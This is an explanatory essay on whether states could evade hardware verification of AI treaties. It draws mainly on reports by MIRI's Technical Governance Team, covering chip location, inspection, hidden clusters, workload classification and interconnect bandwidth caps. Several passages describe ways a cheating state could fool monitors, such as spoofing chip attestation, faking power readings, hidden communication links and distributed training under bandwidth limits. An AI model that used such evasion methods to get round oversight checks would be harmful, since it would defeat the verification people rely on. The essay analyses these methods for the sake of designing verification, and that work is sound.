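# Can states evade hardware verification of international AI agreements? The answer of MIRI's Technical Governance Team

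## The objection, the reports and the adversary they assume

Hardware verification of an AI agreement means checking whether a state is keeping its promises about artificial intelligence by checking where its computer chips are, how many it has and what they are computing. No treaty relies on it yet. Researchers study it because some of them want governments to limit the development of very powerful AI, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such a limit if it has to trust the other to comply. Much of the detailed work comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI argues that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that states should agree to stop development before anyone builds one.

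One common objection that MIRI has tried to answer is that countries would simply cheat. The technical version of this objection is that they could evade hardware verification.

### Why the checks start with chips

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the output is good. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Both consist of basic arithmetic, and at scale both run on the same kind of specialised processor, the AI chip. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP.

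*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) gives the combined peak speed of sixteen H100s as 15,840 trillion operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, they would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A thousand times as many chips would take under eighteen hours. Anyone who wants a large model soon therefore needs thousands of chips, and normally puts them in one building, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. A developer can also use distributed training, which spreads the run over groups of chips that are far apart or have only slow connections between them. This wastes some computing power, but the developer does not need one large, noticeable building.

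Algorithms and data are as important to AI as chips, but they are much harder to police. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argued in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that anyone can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can refuse to export. Few companies make the best chips, and TSMC alone produces about 90 per cent of them.

### The objection

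A government that signs an agreement and intends to break it controls the building, the chips and the code, so whatever an inspector learns remotely has passed through equipment the government controls. If a chip signs its reports with a secret key, the government can try to extract the key and use it to send reports from another machine in that chip's name. It can also tamper with the monitoring hardware, disguise a forbidden training job as inference, or use chips that nobody else knows about. The usual remedy for any of these tricks is to add another device, which will also sit in a building the government controls.

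Some critics add a claim about motive. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States published an argument that China favours arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat" (NIPP, 2026). On this view, American firms would more or less obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. NIPP cites Germany under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet nuclear arms control as precedents. This prediction about intentions doesn't settle whether the cheating would work. MIRI's team already assumes bad intentions, so its dispute with such critics is about whether the cheating would be detected.

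Experts disagree widely about whether verification can be built into hardware to a standard that rival states could use on each other. The UN board reported that optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was totally impossible.

### The two reports

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the available checks. They suggest reading the report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement, and they state that its views are their own, not MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found up to a hundred separate measures in Scher and Thiergart's survey.

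Scher and Thiergart organise these measures around three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model's abilities are genuine. They don't claim that these are the best goals for a treaty. Ideally, they write, states would ban dangerous AI development itself, but nobody can yet say precisely which development is dangerous. The size of a training run is a rough stand-in that a verifier can at least try to measure. Some critics focus instead on capability. A commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, treats the impossibility of verifying a model's capability as the problem that "sinks the pause". A limit on training size doesn't require anyone to verify capability, although it works only as well as training size tracks capability.

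A year later the team turned from surveying tools to drafting a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full text under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. The main terms are these:

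| Subject | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Prohibited |
| New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (a "covered chip cluster"), worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owner must declare it and place it in a monitored facility |

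The ceiling is low. Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of the draft that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because a ceiling on operations constrains developers less as they learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues believe the whole package would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but they warn that advances in AI could undo this.

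MIRI's later publications mostly restate these positions. Its March 2026 *Summary* of the 2024 survey repeats both the hope and the admitted weaknesses, and its May 2026 *Summary* of the draft agreement keeps the same training thresholds. The clearest correction came in April 2026, when MIRI acknowledged that a cheater could train a model across many groups of chips, each below the limit for declaration. The team responded by adding a 1,280-gigabyte memory cap to the definition of a covered chip cluster.

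The team has also moved some way towards its critics, with less publicity, on whether inspectors need to know where the chips are. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that sufficiently tamper-proof chips might one day make this unnecessary, because an international body could govern them remotely. Scher and colleagues were more sceptical in the 2025 draft, writing that an owner could probably get round remote checks on a chip in an unknown place, for example by declining to update its software. By June 2026 Cankaya was assuming cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment for the foreseeable future, in a working paper from the same team, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

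### The assumed adversary

Scher and Thiergart accept most of the objection's assumptions. They assume that the cheating state is one of the most capable in the world and has physical access to the chips. They place it in the top category of a scale that security researchers use to rank attackers. They also assume it may spend billions of dollars on the forbidden AI project and billions more on defeating the checks.

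Scher and Thiergart warn against treating AI companies' training methods as fixed, because companies choose those methods for being cheap and a state with the budget they assume could choose others. For example, a monitoring method might work only because training normally runs at full efficiency. A company might never accept a 20 per cent slowdown to fool it, but a government seeking a strategic advantage would. The team's later work suggests that the assumed budget is about the right order of magnitude. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its July workshop papers, under $4 billion of hardware in small, scattered groups would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling.

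Cankaya assumes an even stronger adversary. In his model the government and all its domestic companies collude, so inspectors can't rely on any local firm to report honestly. The colluders can also rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it works reliably. The inspecting state is an adversary too, since it may want to use its access to steal model weights and code. No state would therefore accept a check that exposes every secret in the building, even though such a check would satisfy the inspector.

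Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers possible violators other than states, including established AI companies, which are skilled but generally law-abiding, and rogue academics, who have few resources. A covert state project is the hard case for hardware checks because it has money and secrecy, and may have data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

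The 2024 threat model has a limit, because Scher and Thiergart think their checks on chip use are unlikely to withstand a superintelligent AI working for a cheating state. Cankaya already assumes that states will use AI to strengthen their cyberattacks. So the claim that verification is feasible holds only for a limited time, and how long depends on the same AI progress that the agreement is supposed to stop.

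### What would count as success

No one in this debate promises perfect detection. Scher and Thiergart propose that verification and enforcement should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-day run would then take over 27 years. They add that weaker checks are still worth having, especially in combination.

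Improved algorithms would gradually offset a hundredfold handicap. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate the handicap would be gone in a little over four years. A December 2025 MIRI post suggested that the factor for catching up with existing models might be as high as 60 per year, which would shorten that time to less than fourteen months. Algorithmic progress is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips, and it means that the 100-times standard can't be judged from the hardware alone.

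How much doubt a government should tolerate is partly a political question. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, where each side's position reflected a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, which seismologists could not make for it. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

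Verification also mainly detects secret violations. It does much less against a state that expels the inspectors and starts training openly. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on detection and leave enforcement aside. Scher and colleagues say that the draft's methods for catching covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". A few tools could help with both detection and enforcement. For example, a chip that needed a regularly renewed licence would stop working for a state that left the agreement, provided the chip's protection against tampering held. Otherwise the draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action against the facilities.

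The two problems meet in a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography. A state that wants to stay undetected will refrain from cheating when

*probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.*

This rule suits the verifier because a covert cheat has to stay hidden every time, while inspectors need to catch it only once, which favours several layers of checks. But if a state expects to gain more from a secret superintelligence project than it fears losing through exposure, even certain detection won't deter it, and Scher and Thiergart accept that the gains may look very large. Detection then helps only if other states have the time and resolve to act on it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft is weak here because it lets existing chips keep running. A state that broke out openly might therefore move quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could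 take a decade or more. They kept the chips because inference on today's models is valuable, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce would suffice.

The team's answer to the charge of cheating is therefore conditional. Most of the technical checks need years of development before they are ready for this kind of adversary, but physical access can often replace them. For instance, an inspector who reads the code running on a chip doesn't need a tamper-proof device to report on it. Several imperfect checks together can also be enough if governments want an agreement badly enough to allow them. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) likewise propose giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of relying on futuristic technology.

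This substitution would require governments to give inspectors access to model code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart expect in some futures to be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They also concede that an inspector may struggle to be sure that the code shown is the code in use. In 2025 the team saw no political will for an agreement on such terms. There has been some movement since. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. But even full access would cover only the places inspectors know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail.

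## Accounting for every AI chip

A verifier has to know where a state's chips are before it can judge how they are being used. The chips can transmit their location, or people can count them in person. Scher and Thiergart want states to pursue both methods, but only counting is ready for use against a hostile government.

### Locating a chip from a distance

The electronic method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must have come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. A ten-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Repeating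 the test from servers in several countries gives a circle around each server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The location is imprecise, which Scher and Thiergart consider partly an advantage, because a state has to reveal only the general area.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed the reply up to make it seem closer. To make a chip appear to be in another country, a cheater therefore needs a device there that holds the chip's stolen key. The signed reply is a form of attestation, which is signed data from a chip about itself, and its reliability depends on the key staying secret.

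NVIDIA's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing chips were probably still insecure against the most capable states. They inferred this from an apparent lack of very rigorous testing, not from a demonstrated theft, and said it was hard to be confident.

Even with better protection for the key, a chip could still contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone builds in during design or manufacture. Each side might have to examine the other's designs and test finished chips to rule this out. Chips already in use also lack firmware (built-in control software) that tracks their location, and owners can refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling this firmware with security patches, but they expect that to work mainly on individuals and much less on state projects.

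Engineers could get a trustworthy key sooner by leaving the AI chip unchanged and putting a simpler processor beside it, which is one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The second processor holds the key and answers the servers. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and can destroy the AI chip if anyone tampers with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another year for mass production and installation. The extra processor can be slow, which makes it easier to secure and to produce in quantity. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had put a backdoor in it. A technician also has to install it by hand, so a verifier can protect only the chips it has already found.

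Building the same protection into the AI chips themselves would take longer. The 2025 draft agreement uses an estimate of two to five years by Aarne, Fist and Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2024. They assumed that a capable state might try to break the chips but would face serious consequences if caught. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they restarted the two-to-five-year count. They added one to two years for retrofitting old chips, or about four for replacing them. On those figures, most of the world's AI chips would have secure hardware between late 2028 and late 2034.

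Companies have meanwhile built weaker location checks to stop smugglers. NVIDIA announced optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their chips. The software also communicates with NVIDIA's servers to locate the chips, about as precisely as other internet services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. In November 2026 NVIDIA made it compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, which must use it to prove where their chips are, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. A seller can impose this on a customer who wants more chips, but has little power over a government that already has its chips and keeps them offline.

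The US Congress has been considering a legal requirement, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a dispute over whether companies could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that NVIDIA staff told him the company could comply, though never in writing.

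The bill would be a modest step even if it passed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, notes that timed replies are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose under the March 2026 version. Another is "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners could move chips away before an inspection they expected. A larger problem for a treaty based on the bill is that it covers chips in foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States.

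### Counting by hand

The low-technology method starts with each state declaring its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then check a random sample against the chips' unique identifiers. Because they examine the chips in person, a stolen key would not help a state deceive them. Between visits, inspectors watch the chips through cameras they have installed, and both sides monitor the exits to stop anyone from carrying chips out. As a precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up registers and inspections in under a year, and jointly monitored exits in under two.

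New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than twenty factories make them. Under the 2025 draft, monitoring would run from the fabrication of the processor and its memory through packaging, sale and transport to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

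Koopmanschap and Barten think this part would work. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, states could halt production. If no new chips leak out, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The passage of time would then partly help the verifier, since AI chips typically last only a few years and a cheater couldn't replace them.

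The millions of chips already in use are harder to account for. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking the chips themselves rather than looking for the buildings that house them. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A state that could train one model across twenty such sites could use 100,000 chips without any conspicuous building. Inspecting every sizeable data centre would also waste effort, because more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI in 2024, and it would cause political trouble, because some data centres house classified government networks. The team still wants to monitor data centres as a supplement to tracking chips.

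The 2025 draft would therefore require each state to gather its chips where inspectors can monitor them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every party would locate all its covered chip clusters (those above 16 H100-equivalents), list them in a register and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move into bigger facilities, and their owners could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this the only currently feasible option short of destroying the chips.

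### What a hidden cluster could do

Gathering declared chips does nothing about a cluster that a government leaves off the list. Appendix D of the draft contains a calculation of how quickly such a cluster could break the agreement. It assumes H100s working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, or about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second each:

*time to the Strict Threshold = 10^24 ÷ (number of H100s × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds.*

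The table shows the results, the draft's target dates for registering clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what an outsider could see if nobody tried to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Mostly; about 10 megawatts and large cooling plant |
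| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 | With difficulty; cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

The target date for finding clusters of each size is about when a run begun on the first day would finish, which leaves almost no slack. The last date is also hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. The two are consistent only if owners declare their small clusters on time and the authorities then spend up to two years looking for undeclared ones.

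The Strict Threshold is also only the point at which a run becomes illegal. A government that hid 10,000 H100s for a year could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 300 times the limit. With 1,000 chips it could reach about 30 times the limit, and with 100 about three times. A state seeking a large advantage would therefore want the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to see if the chips are in one place.

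Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, regard hardware control as a promising way to enforce an agreement. But they conclude that detection degrades sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even when nobody is hiding anything. If a state does try to hide its chips, they don't think a verifier could rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

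Their evidence for the first claim is mostly about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. Smaller sites use ordinary air-cooled equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

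That sample contained only four facilities below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single piece of open research, so it is best read as the point where one public method stopped working. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They are even less sure about deliberate concealment, which they say they investigated too little.

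They also use sales and ownership data from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch could place only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in particular facilities, although it had looked only for large ones. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million chips would also be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

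MIRI's team doesn't really dispute the detection limits. Scher and colleagues write that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, that detection at 1,000 is unclear, and that it may become quite difficult below 100. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, suggesting that a search for buildings might be effective above 50,000 chips. The team replies to the objection that a verifier also has sources of information that don't depend on seeing the building.

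Sales records are the most important of these. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, and chips can later pass to someone else. The team estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in late 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up there. He said the company hadn't known, and if so, an inspector who read its books wouldn't have known either.

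The draft may also overrate what foreign inspectors would learn from these records. For clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities. This is odd, because in their plan the domestic authorities see complete records while foreign inspectors might only check samples. For chips made in China, the records would come from firms such as Huawei, and a cheating government could order those firms to falsify them. Production tracking would solve this problem for future chips. For existing ones, the verifier would need sources that the government doesn't control, such as foreign suppliers, intercepted communications or informants in the smuggling trade.

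Whistleblowers are one such source, and the draft offers them asylum and voids any contract that would silence them. Their reports don't depend on the hardware, though a small site employs fewer people who could report it.

The draft has a serious flaw in how it lets inspectors follow up tips. It provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours while officials watch the site and may search vehicles leaving it. That leaves little time to empty a large data centre. But each inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, and the accuser could still act on its own intelligence. Negotiators could fix this flaw by taking away the suspected state's vote. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections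 a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees to change the number. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above one megawatt worldwide, so inspectors could use challenge inspections only to confirm a good lead.

The hidden-chip objection therefore shows that no one can promise to find every cluster above 16 H100s. It is weaker against the claim that a state would struggle to hide tens of thousands of chips for years, because the state's buyers, suppliers, builders and staff would all have to avoid leaving a usable trace. How often they would leave one is unknown, and neither the team nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate it.

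### Why the dangerous cluster shrinks

Better algorithms make this problem worse every year. Suppose that 10,000 H100s are enough today to train a dangerous model in an acceptable time. The team uses a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. If that continues, about 1,100 chips would be enough after two years and about 120 after four. In just under six years the number would fall below 16, and the draft doesn't require anyone to declare so few chips.

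That estimate may be too low. At MIRI's upper figure of 60 a year, the same decline would take about 19 months. Scher and Thiergart also warned that AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress by taking over AI research. Chips' performance per watt has also risen about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, after three years a site with the capacity of 5,000 H100s would draw about 1.5 megawatts instead of 6.

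Officials could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately for thirty days, and keeping them lower after that requires the Executive Council's agreement. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible new limit for undeclared clusters. But with each reduction, inspectors must also search for smaller sites, which are the hardest for them to find.

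The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. They would control or ban work on making general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, on approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and on distributed-training methods that let developers avoid monitored facilities. If the restrictions held, a cluster too small to be dangerous at the start would stay that way for longer, and the verifier would have more time to find the rest.

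Enforcing them requires monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and propose interviews and checks on where former AI researchers now work. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a secret project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people developing a new kind of AI on commonly available hardware, which wouldn't require a hidden cluster.

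## Telling permitted chip use from prohibited training

Once inspectors have found a state's chips and put cameras on them, they still need to know whether the chips are running existing models, which the draft agreement allows, or doing a prohibited training run. Inspectors could tell by reading the code, but governments may treat the code as a state secret. Scher and Thiergart therefore looked for ways to recognise training without it, a problem researchers call workload classification.

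### Measuring chips from outside

Sensors can record how much power a chip draws, how busy its arithmetic units are and how much data passes between servers. Training and inference tend to differ on these measures. In training, thousands of chips process large batches of text and exchange results every few seconds. In inference, a model first processes a prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During this second stage, the chip often waits for data from memory, so its arithmetic units are less busy and it draws less power.

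Scher and Thiergart think a state could fake these readings without losing much efficiency. In their illustration, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20 per cent (companies rarely publish the real figures). A cheater could slow its training until it also used 20 per cent, but the run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. They suggest a 20 per cent slowdown might be enough to fake some measurements. They aren't sure that anyone can control a chip precisely enough to fool a classifier, but they consider it fairly likely, because the state can run any code it wants. Both slowdowns are far smaller than the hundredfold slowdown the team wants to impose.

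Even an honest state's chip use would be hard to classify. The country that builds the classifier would train it on measurements of its own chips, while the other country may use different models, software or even chip designs. An unusual reading could mean cheating or an unfamiliar system.

### Recording an approved workload

One remedy is to let inspectors see the code briefly. The operator runs a common, permitted job, such as inference with a particular version of Meta's Llama 3 70B model on 128 H100s. Inspectors read the code while the job runs and record the chips' power draw and network traffic. After that, they rely on the sensors and ask to see the code again only if the readings drift from the recording.

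This makes cheating much harder, because the cheater has to make training resemble one particular job on the same chips, not just inference in general. The method is also practical if, as Scher and Thiergart expect, a large share of chips run a small number of popular models. It also protects some secrets, because the readings probably don't depend on what the model is writing about. Inspectors could watch the model answer questions about sport and never see the questions about national security. They would still learn a lot about the code, so they might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home.

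The evidence for this method is thin. Scher and Thiergart cite three earlier studies that identified computing jobs from such measurements, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier. Their view that recordings might work even against a competent state is therefore an informed guess. To test it properly, researchers would have to hire a skilled team to train a model while imitating a recording, and measure how much speed the team lost. If the team lost only half its speed, the recordings would add little. The researchers would also have to let the team practice first, since Cankaya assumes that a state can rehearse on a copy of the monitoring equipment.

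It is also unclear how much the readings vary when nobody is cheating. If the same model produces different readings on 16 chips and on 128, inspectors will need many recordings and will have to see the code again after every major change. They could accept looser matches to avoid false alarms, but that would make cheating harder to detect.

The readings could also become useless even if no one defeats them. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that mutual verification can break down if governments merely think subversion is likely enough. They would then have to show each other everything their chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off.

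### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting interconnect bandwidth. This restricts what the chips can do, so inspectors have less to infer from readings. Inspectors divide the chips into small groups. Chips within a group communicate at full speed, but very little data can pass between groups.

The method relies on a large difference in traffic between training and inference. When many groups of chips train one model in the usual way, each group holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every batch, the groups must average their gradients, which are the numbers used to adjust the model's weights, one for each weight. Groups doing inference only take in prompts and send out answers, so they don't need to exchange anything with each other.

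Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. They use groups of 128 H100s, the size Meta used for most of the model's training, and assume two bytes per gradient. One batch took about 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send, and also receive:

*405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.*

For inference, they scale up a published test on 16 chips to get about 40,000 tokens per second for each group. At 17 bits per token, with eight bits to a byte, that comes to:

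*40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.*

Training in the usual way therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. But a cheater would use distributed training, which needs far less. In DiLoCo, one such method, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others. By 2024 researchers had tried 500 steps between exchanges on a very small model, and 125 steps on a larger one with a slight loss of performance. Others had compressed the updates 117-fold, though only while fine-tuning an existing model. Scher and Thiergart assumed a hundredfold saving from each technique, for a combined saving of 10,000-fold. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second in each direction.

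| Traffic for a group of 128 H100s | Data per second | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB | About 1,000,000 times |
| Training with the assumed 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB | About 100 times |
| Training with a further 100-fold saving | 131 KB | About equal |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB | About two-thirds |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB | About one-seventh |

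The cap would slow the assumed distributed run about a hundredfold, which is the team's standard for success. Cutting the bandwidth that training needs by another hundredfold would defeat the cap. Inspectors couldn't respond by lowering it far, because inference already needs two-thirds of it. They could gain some room by setting a lower cap on outgoing data, since answers need less bandwidth than prompts. Compressing the tokens, perhaps to less than one bit each, would help more. But the cap could also have to rise, because groups of 128 chips may process more text per chip than the 16-chip test suggests, and images and video need much more bandwidth than text. Scher and Thiergart describe their figures as a demonstration and say that a real cap would need advice from AI developers.

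They also checked pipeline parallelism, in which each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group. In their example, 128 groups train a very deep model whose design keeps these results small. The cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with another hundredfold saving. Llama's training processed 2.6 million per second, about 2,000 times the higher figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the model in the example could be much larger than Llama and do more arithmetic for each token. But even at the higher rate, it would process only about 39 billion tokens in a year, which Llama's training processed in a little over four hours.

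Under the cap, honest users would need about 75 days to load the Llama model onto their chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that would occasionally allow fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. Cameras could monitor the switch and inspectors could occasionally check its position, so nobody would need to see the code. They leave the details to later work, and inspectors would still need a way to know what passes through while the connection is open. A cheater could use each opening to exchange updates, but at Llama's pace its groups of chips would train alone for nearly 28,000 steps between openings, far more than the 500 that researchers had tried.

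A hidden communication device would be a more serious weakness. A 500-megabit-per-second connection, as fast as a 5G phone's, would carry nearly five times what the assumed distributed run needs. Inspectors would have to check for secret links and might enclose each group in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. They would also have to make sure nobody had tampered with the network equipment before it arrived. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could solve these problems and estimate that the whole system would take less than two years to put in place.

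The groups in this example are too large for the training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that the team proposed a year later. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, one group of 128 H100s would reach that ceiling in about 91 days without exchanging data with another group. Groups of 16 would take about two years, but small groups are less efficient at inference. If the groups stay at 128, inspectors will need another way to check what each one computes, such as recorded workloads or a FlexHEG.

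### Distributed training since 2024

The margin in the Llama example depends on how far distributed training has improved. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of DiLoCo-style methods, in which a model with 72 billion weights was trained over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. The exchanges took about 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

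This is impressive, but it isn't enough to get around the cap. Covenant's compression figure is relative to 32-bit gradients, but the Llama example uses 16-bit ones, so the comparable figure is about 73. Multiplying that by 30 steps gives a saving of about 2,200-fold on the data each group sends. The saving on data received was smaller, because each group had to download the updates of all the others. With a 2,200-fold saving, the groups in the Llama example would need about 60 megabytes per second, and the cap would slow them by a factor of about 480. The run still fell short of the 10,000-fold saving that the team assumed in 2024.

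The gap is closing, though. INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that another team trained over the internet in 2024, used 8-bit updates and exchanged them every 100 steps. By the same calculation, this reduced communication about 200-fold, so the reduction grew about elevenfold in a little over a year. Two runs don't establish a trend, but two or three more increases of that size would use up the margin.

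It isn't obvious where those increases would come from. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method that Covenant used, found that two bits per transmitted value were enough, with almost no loss in performance. Covenant needed another 12 bits to record each value's position. Lidin and colleagues calculate that perfect coding could reduce those 12 bits to about 7.4, which would cut the total per value by only a third. Larger reductions would require groups to send far fewer values or exchange them far less often. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every 30 harms performance, although a state might accept a worse model.

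Companies also have reasons to improve distributed training that are unrelated to evading a treaty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Google to keep a training run going when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88 per cent of the computing time productive, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system. It matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights and used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The bandwidth saving alone does not threaten the cap, but developers would give up improvements like these under the draft's restrictions on distributed-training research.

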